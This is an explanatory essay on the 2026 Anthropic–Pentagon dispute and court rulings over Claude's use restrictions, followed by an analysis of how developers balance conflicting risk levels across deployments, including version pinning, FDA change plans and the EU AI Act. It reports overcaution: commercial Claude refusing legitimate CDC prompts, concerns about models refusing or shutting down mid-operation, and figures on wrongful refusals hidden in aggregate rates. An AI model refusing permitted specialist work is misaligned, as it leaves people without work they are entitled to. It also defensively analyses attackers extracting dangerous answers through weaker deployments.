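Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. A weapon that acts directly on the model's output has no human check, and neither would a chlorine pump the model controlled. If people had been stopping nine in ten harmful errors, the model would now have to make a tenth as many to keep the risk the same. The California court's account of the negotiations gives no error rate from either side, so outsiders can't tell how far Claude fell short.

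Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials may lawfully hold many separate records about a person, but until recently they lacked the staff to combine them for a whole population. A model could remove that limit without any change in the law. Anthropic also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

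A developer has a stronger case for setting limits over reliability than over surveillance, because it has tested the model and knows how the model fails. It has no similar authority over surveillance policy, though it can warn legislators about what its model makes possible. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

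### The government's argument

The government held that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president who accepts too much risk, but not a company's chief executive. The Pentagon also denied wanting the uses that Anthropic forbade. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD.

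If both statements are sincere, the dispute was mostly about who interprets the limits. "Lethal autonomous warfare" is not sharply defined. A ship's defences may fire on an incoming missile before a sailor could approve the shot, and an officer shouldn't have to ask a supplier whether its contract covers that. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception.

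The distrust grew after a second incident, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the California court found no sign that anyone had tried to stop it. Still, a commander could reasonably worry about a supplier that might object halfway through a campaign.

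Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, developed this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of software that a mission depends on. This is a good argument against vague contract terms and telephone approvals, but a weaker one about Claude Gov's technology, because Anthropic can't switch off a model it has already delivered.

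### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

The contract language OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but prohibits the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's because the Pentagon can loosen it by rewriting Directive 3000.09.

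OpenAI said it would also run its models in the cloud and keep control of its own safety filters. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral judge, since his company competes with OpenAI. Neither company has published evidence of how well such filters work on classified tasks.

Anthropic and OpenAI protected themselves in nearly opposite ways. Anthropic kept a promise it couldn't enforce, while OpenAI accepted a broad clause and kept technical safeguards. If the Pentagon mainly fears that software will stop during an operation, a supplier-controlled filter that can block answers could be a greater danger than an unenforceable promise.

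### Two laws and two rulings

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it 2–1 on 25 September. The courts disagreed partly because the designations rest on different statutes, a difference Anthropic had pointed out in its appeal brief.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
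| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it |
| Does Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Advance notice | The Pentagon should have heard Anthropic first | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |

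Judge Rita Lin in California interpreted the statute at issue as a defence against hidden sabotage, such as malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. In its risk assessment, the Pentagon warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

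The assessment was four pages long. Under the Pentagon's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have prepared it. Michael wrote it instead while still negotiating the contract, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Two days later he emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. The law also required the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures, and Lin found no sign that it had. Whatever one thinks of Anthropic's restrictions, this was a poor way to assess a risk, because Michael had a stake in the answer and already knew which one his superior wanted.

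The D.C. Circuit's majority gave more weight to uncertainty. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks, in one case for a public-health agency using the commercial version. The argument over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

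At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her concern was valid, because even a model that never changes can behave unexpectedly in an unfamiliar situation. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so replacing it with a competitor's model wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

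According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kevin Frazier also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe the threats the law should address.

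On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), published on 20 November, Samuel Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't appear to have decided by early December.

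### Who sets the level now

The rulings agree that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. It can therefore set the acceptable risk level for its own operations and reject a developer whose terms are stricter. Lin's order did not require it to use Claude. The D.C. Circuit went further and held that balancing the risks of a new technology is part of the secretary's responsibility.

Neither ruling requires a developer to sell a model without limits, so a developer can still decline the work, as Anthropic did. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts did not have to decide whether the government can force a company to supply a model on the government's terms.

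The courts disagree about what consequences may follow a refusal. Lin struck down the government-wide ban and the order that contractors avoid Anthropic entirely. The D.C. Circuit's decision leaves the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. In the California case, government lawyers said the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude for other customers or as a tool to write software for a national-security system, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But they added that the Pentagon could forbid using Claude to write that software by other means.

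Other developers may have reason to worry about the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Signing the "any lawful use" clause doesn't change the weights of a company's model, so the model could still refuse an order as unexpectedly as Claude.

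The Pentagon could reduce that danger by measuring it. If a model handled 3,000 representative requests without a wrongful refusal, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that its rate of wrongful refusals was below about 1 in 1,000. The Pentagon already tests each new Claude model on imitations of its real tasks. A contract could set maximum error and refusal rates for each kind of mission and require new tests for every version. With such a contract, Anthropic and the Pentagon could have argued about test results instead of trust. A developer could also lift its ban on a use once the model met the agreed rate.

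A more reliable model might eventually satisfy Anthropic's objection to using Claude in autonomous weapons. It would also be better at watching millions of people, so the company's objection to surveillance would grow stronger as the model improved. No error rate can settle how much surveillance a democracy should permit, and Congress has more authority to decide that than either the Pentagon or a developer.

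## What to do when acceptable risk levels conflict

Customers who share a model can create problems for each other even without a disagreement about principle like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A safeguard that protects the public may block a doctor's legitimate question. An update that a consumer app needs today may invalidate the tests done on a medical device that uses the same model. People may be able to get from a permissive deployment what a strict one withholds, and one product may have to meet separate requirements under two laws.

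### When the model refuses legitimate work

In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The US District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the refusals to the CDC's use of this version instead of Claude Gov. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with the government and partner companies to allow uses that suited the agency's mission and expertise. The court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent, or that it disliked the solution.

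The commercial safeguards may well have been right for the public, but the cut-off formula implies that an agency that investigates outbreaks should have a more permissive filter, because refusals do more damage to its work and its staff are less likely to mean harm.

Changing the access took time. In an email to the Pentagon sent between December 2025 and early March 2026, Anthropic described the CDC problem as "almost resolved". An agency that discovers the refusals during an epidemic may not be able to wait, so it should test the model on its real questions beforehand.

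The court's order doesn't give the share of the CDC's prompts that Claude refused. Developers' published figures usually combine all users, which can hide a serious problem for specialists. For example, the two-stage filter that Cunningham and colleagues described refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If infectious-disease specialists sent 1 in 1,000 of all requests and received every refusal, the filter would refuse half of their requests while its overall refusal rate stayed at 0.05%.

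A specialist customer therefore has to measure how often the model refuses its legitimate requests. It could collect 300 real requests from its staff, ask two experts to confirm that each is legitimate, and count the refusals. With 15 refusals, the measured rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. The experts should also count answers from a weaker fallback model and answers that leave out the part the user needed, because both can look like normal replies.

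### When one deployment needs an update and another needs stability

Suppose users find that the model behind the chat app sometimes recommends a dangerous mix of medicines, seriously injuring someone every two days. The developer can fix the model today. The hospital's triage assistant runs on the same model, and the hospital needs about eight weeks to collect 1,500 new urgent cases for a test. If the app waited for the hospital, about 28 more people would be seriously injured.

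The usual solution is **version pinning**. The developer gives each release a fixed name and keeps the older ones running. The hospital's software requests the exact release the hospital tested, so the app can move to the new release while the hospital stays on the old one.

However, a product can change even if the model's weights don't. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists other parts that may change, including prompts, document retrieval methods, filters, and the software that coordinates them. For example, when Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology filter in August, a hospital assistant pinned to Fable 5 would have begun getting many of its biology answers from Fable 5 instead of Opus 5, although neither model's weights had changed. The hospital should therefore ask the developer to pin the filters and the fallback model too,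 or at least to announce changes to them.

It also needs a way to notice unannounced changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls for this. One simple control would be to send the assistant the same 200 test files every night and alert somebody if its error rate or refusal rate moves outside the usual range. This would reveal a large change quickly but would probably miss a rare new error.

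#### Approving changes in advance

American device makers can also get permission for some updates before they make them. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker submits a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

- the changes the maker intends to make
- how it will develop, test and introduce them
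- how they could affect the device's benefits and risks

If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The first such plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that makers should describe what would trigger a return to the previous version. A new version also needs a new device identifier, which should help investigators tell which version was running when a patient was hurt.

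A triage company's plan might allow it to adopt a later release of the same model if the new release makes no harmful errors on 1,500 stored urgent cases and then performs well in a two-week silent trial. The company would promise to return to the old release if nurses began correcting the assistant twice as often. It could keep that promise only if the developer kept the old release available.

These plans suit changes that the device maker controls. A triage company can describe how it will add hospitals to its training data, but it can't describe what a model developer will do next year. Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify fully in advance. A plan could perhaps specify the test that any new release must pass instead of the change itself, but the FDA hasn't said it would accept this. In its August discussion paper, the agency considered options for handling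 updates, including updates by an outside developer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the options range from a record in the maker's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change.

#### When the tested version has a known flaw

When somebody finds a fault in the old release the hospital has pinned, the hospital has to choose between a version it knows is flawed and one it hasn't tested.

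Let *A* be the extra harms a year from the known flaw, *B* the extra harms a year if the new release turns out to be bad, and *q* the chance that it is bad. Over the same period, updating at once causes less expected harm if

*q* × *B* < *A*

Suppose the flaw adds one error in every 1,000 of the hospital's 100,000 yearly uses. If each error has a 5% chance of causing harm, those 100 errors would cause 5 harms a year. A bad release might make an error in 1 in 100 uses, which would cause 50 harms a year. The hospital should update at once only if it thinks the chance of a bad release is below 10%. Keeping the old release during the eight weeks of testing would cause about 0.8 extra harms.

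The hospital can often avoid this choice. If the flaw affects only files from one type of monitor, it can send patients with that monitor straight to a nurse and keep the old release for everyone else. It can also shorten the test by keeping a private set of past cases and running the new release on them overnight. Hall Render describes a similar idea in the FDA's paper, where tests done before a device goes on sale serve as a baseline for later versions.

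Running both releases on the same cases saves even more work. If they agree on 98% of 1,500 cases, a clinician has to read only the 30 where they differ. On the other 1,470, the new release makes the same errors as the old one, whose record the hospital already knows. The hospital should regularly replace some of the cases, because a supplier that keeps adjusting its product to pass the same set may improve its score without improving patient care.

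The hospital has less choice when a fix addresses a danger that affects every deployment of the model. If attackers learn how to get help with a weapon from the old release, the developer can't keep that release running just because a device maker tested it. The developer could add a new filter around the old weights, which would change the hospital's product less than new weights would. If the filter didn't work, the developer would have to withdraw the release, and the hospital would need to run triage without the assistant until it had tested a replacement.

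### When a permissive deployment supplies what a strict one withholds

Suppose an attacker wants one dangerous answer about a poison and is willing to try all four deployments of the model. The hospital's filter is more permissive because doctors treat poisonings, and a stolen login is enough to use it. The attacker has a 5% chance of getting the answer there within a year, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 in each of the others. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success somewhere is

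1 − 0.999³ × 0.95 ≈ 5.3%

The next table shows what happens when the developer improves different checks.

| Change | Chance that the attacker gets the answer |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.3% |
| The three strict deployments become ten times harder to misuse | 5.0% |
| The hospital's deployment becomes ten times harder to misuse | 0.8% |
| The hospital's deployment becomes as hard to misuse as the others | 0.4% |

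Almost all of the risk comes from the weakest access check. This largely holds even if the attempts aren't independent, because the total risk can't be lower than the 5% at the hospital. Better filters in the app would inconvenience millions of users and barely affect the attacker.

The risk also grows with the number of trusted accounts. If each account has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of falling into hostile hands, a programme with 2,000 accounts has an 18% chance of losing at least one in a year. With 20,000 accounts, the chance is 86%. A developer that relaxes safeguards for a few vetted hospitals and then extends the offer to every clinic raises the risk considerably, even if it vets each clinic just as carefully. It can compensate by limiting what each account unlocks. An emergency doctor, for example, needs to know how to treat nerve-agent poisoning but doesn't need instructions for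 making the agent.

The app can reasonably answer questions about facts in any toxicology textbook, since refusing protects hardly anyone. But if the only other source is the developer's own hospital product, a determined attacker's ability to get the answer there is a poor reason for the app to give it too, because the developer can fix the hospital product's weak check.

This kind of leakage affects harms that somebody seeks out. Nobody looks for a deployment that will give them an outdated blood pressure reading, so a lax error limit in the app doesn't raise the hospital's error rate in the same way. But an overly strict hospital system can lead staff to take risky questions to the app. If the hospital's assistant refuses too many questions about drugs, a nurse may ask the chat app on a phone instead. The app has no access to the patient's record and leaves no entry in the hospital's logs,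 and the hospital has the least control over its answers.

### When two laws cover one product

A company that sells a triage assistant in the EU has to comply with both the AI Act and medical device law. These laws each require it to manage risks, keep technical documents and monitor the product after sale. It can usually satisfy both by following the stricter rule, so the main problem is duplicated work.

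The amendment to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), created a way to reduce that work. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which contain most of a provider's obligations for high-risk systems. It can do so only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty in question and the limit does not reduce the overall protection that the AI Act provides.

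The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, specifying which systems and duties this covers. It might decide, for instance, that device law already matches the AI Act on risk management, so a triage company would need only one risk file. If device law had weaker requirements on bias in training data, the AI Act's duty on data would still apply.

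The hospital would notice little difference, because the Commission can't use this power to limit the deployer's duties in Articles 26 and 27.

Article 2(13) covers systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or parts of them. The triage assistant is probably also high-risk as a listed use, and the duties for listed uses begin on 2 December 2027, eight months before those for devices. A delegated act would need to state whether a limit applies to both sets of duties. Otherwise a company might have to produce a document in December 2027 that it could have left out in August 2028.

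The amendment went further for machinery, removing most of the AI Act's direct requirements for AI in machines and directing the Commission to write corresponding ones into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stayed under both the AI Act and medical device law, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. But a separate Commission proposal would treat devices more like machinery, applying the AI Act's high-risk requirements to them only if a later act required it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

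The European Parliament's health committee settled its position on the wider reform of device law on 3 December 2026, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is fair. If devices left the AI Act before device law had its own rules on, for example, training data, neither law would cover them properly in the meantime.

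Joint technical standards would help whichever proposal succeeds. The Commission must now ask Europe's standards bodies for standards covering both the AI Act and the product laws, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until those exist, a triage company would benefit from keeping one file listing each duty under both laws and the evidence that meets the stricter version.

### Four remedies compared

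A developer and its customers can respond to most of these conflicts in four ways.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence needed | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest level for every deployment | Lost answers and expensive checks where they help little | Tests at the strictest level, plus a count of wrongful refusals | Strictness about one harm increases another |
| Separate versions | Testing and maintaining each version | Tests of each version, and of the access check between them | The permissive version leaks, or an old version misses a fix |
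| Protective layer outside the model | Equipment or conventional software, and its upkeep | The layer's failure rate and its independence from the model | It shares a fault with the model or doesn't cover the hazard |
| Refusing the deployment | The benefits of the use | A comparison with what people would do instead | People turn to a less suitable tool |

Applying the strictest level everywhere can be very expensive. If the hospital refers 5% of its 100,000 yearly cases to a nurse and each review takes five minutes, the reviews take about 420 hours a year. The same rule in an app with a billion uses a year would require 50 million reviews, mostly of recipes and holiday plans, and about 2,600 people working full time to do them.

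The strictest level is also often hard to identify. The app needs a lower error rate than the hospital to keep its total harms equally low, while the hospital needs to treat each patient more carefully. A filter that blocks every question about poisons is a strict safeguard against misuse, but it also blocks urgent questions about a child who has swallowed bleach.

Separate versions solve that problem but multiply the testing. If each of four versions needs 15,000 clean tests and the developer updates them twice a year, the total is 120,000 tests a year. The burden is much smaller if the versions have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Customers can then share many of the results for questions on which no safeguard intervenes, provided the tests match their own conditions. It is therefore usually better to try varying the filters before training a separate model.

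A safeguard outside the model does not change the weights and creates no permissive version that someone could steal. Examples include a water plant's interlock and a hospital's link to the bedside monitor. Such safeguards work only where a simple check can detect the harm, so they do not work for a patient who looks well but is not.

Refusing a deployment needs evidence too. Suppose a hospital's nurses put 1 in 300 urgent patients in the slow queue without the AI assistant and 1 in 400 with it. The hospital's limit is 1 in 500, so the assistant doesn't meet it. But among 10,000 urgent patients a year, removing the assistant would raise the number of errors from 25 to about 33. The hospital might sensibly keep the assistant for a fixed period while it looks for improvements, as long as it has actually measured how its nurses perform without the assistant.

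### An order for choosing

The cheapest remedy that works is usually the best, with one exception for risks that reach beyond the deployment. That suggests the following order:

1. Check the model-wide limit. If an arrangement would push the total risk above it, the developer must tighten access or refuse, however useful the deployment is.
2. Look for a change that helps the strict deployment and costs the others almost nothing, and make it everywhere.
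3. Add a protective layer outside the model if one can recognise the harm.
4. Create separate versions, varying the safeguards and release dates before the weights.
5. Narrow the deployment, or refuse it if no narrower use is worthwhile.

A protective layer comes before separate versions in the order mainly because the layer's failure rate is easier to establish. A developer might reverse the two if the layer were very expensive and the customers were few and easy to vet.

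The conflict between the hospital and the consumer app over outdated blood pressure readings is the easiest to settle. Showing the time of every reading doesn't make the app worse and sometimes helps its users, so the developer should train the model to do it in every deployment. The hospital should also connect its assistant to the bedside monitor, since a better-trained model may still pick the wrong number.

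Instructions for making a chemical weapon fall under the model-wide limit, so neither deployment should supply them. Advice on treating an overdose adds little to that risk, but the app's filter may block it because anonymous users sometimes ask about lethal doses intending harm. No outside device can detect a user's intentions, so the hospital needs its own safeguards, which the developer could tie to a staff login on a hospital computer with a patient's record open. The app can keep its stricter filter, but when it declines to answer, it should direct people to a poison helpline or an ambulance because some of them will be seeking help for a sick child.

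The app and the hospital should get updates on separate dates. The app takes the new model the day it is released, while the hospital keeps its tested release until the new one has passed on the stored cases. They should agree in advance on how to handle urgent fixes. If a flaw affects only a few patients, the hospital can send them to a nurse, but if the danger is model-wide, it accepts the new filter or switches the assistant off.

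If the assistant still can't meet the error limit for triage, and nurses do at least as well without it, the hospital should narrow the deployment. The assistant could turn a nurse's dictation into notes and look up drug interactions while the nurse decides the order in which patients are seen. The hospital would have to set an error limit for those tasks too. It should have the narrower tool working before it bans the chat app from the ward, because nurses will still have questions about drugs during night shifts and most could use the app on their own phones.
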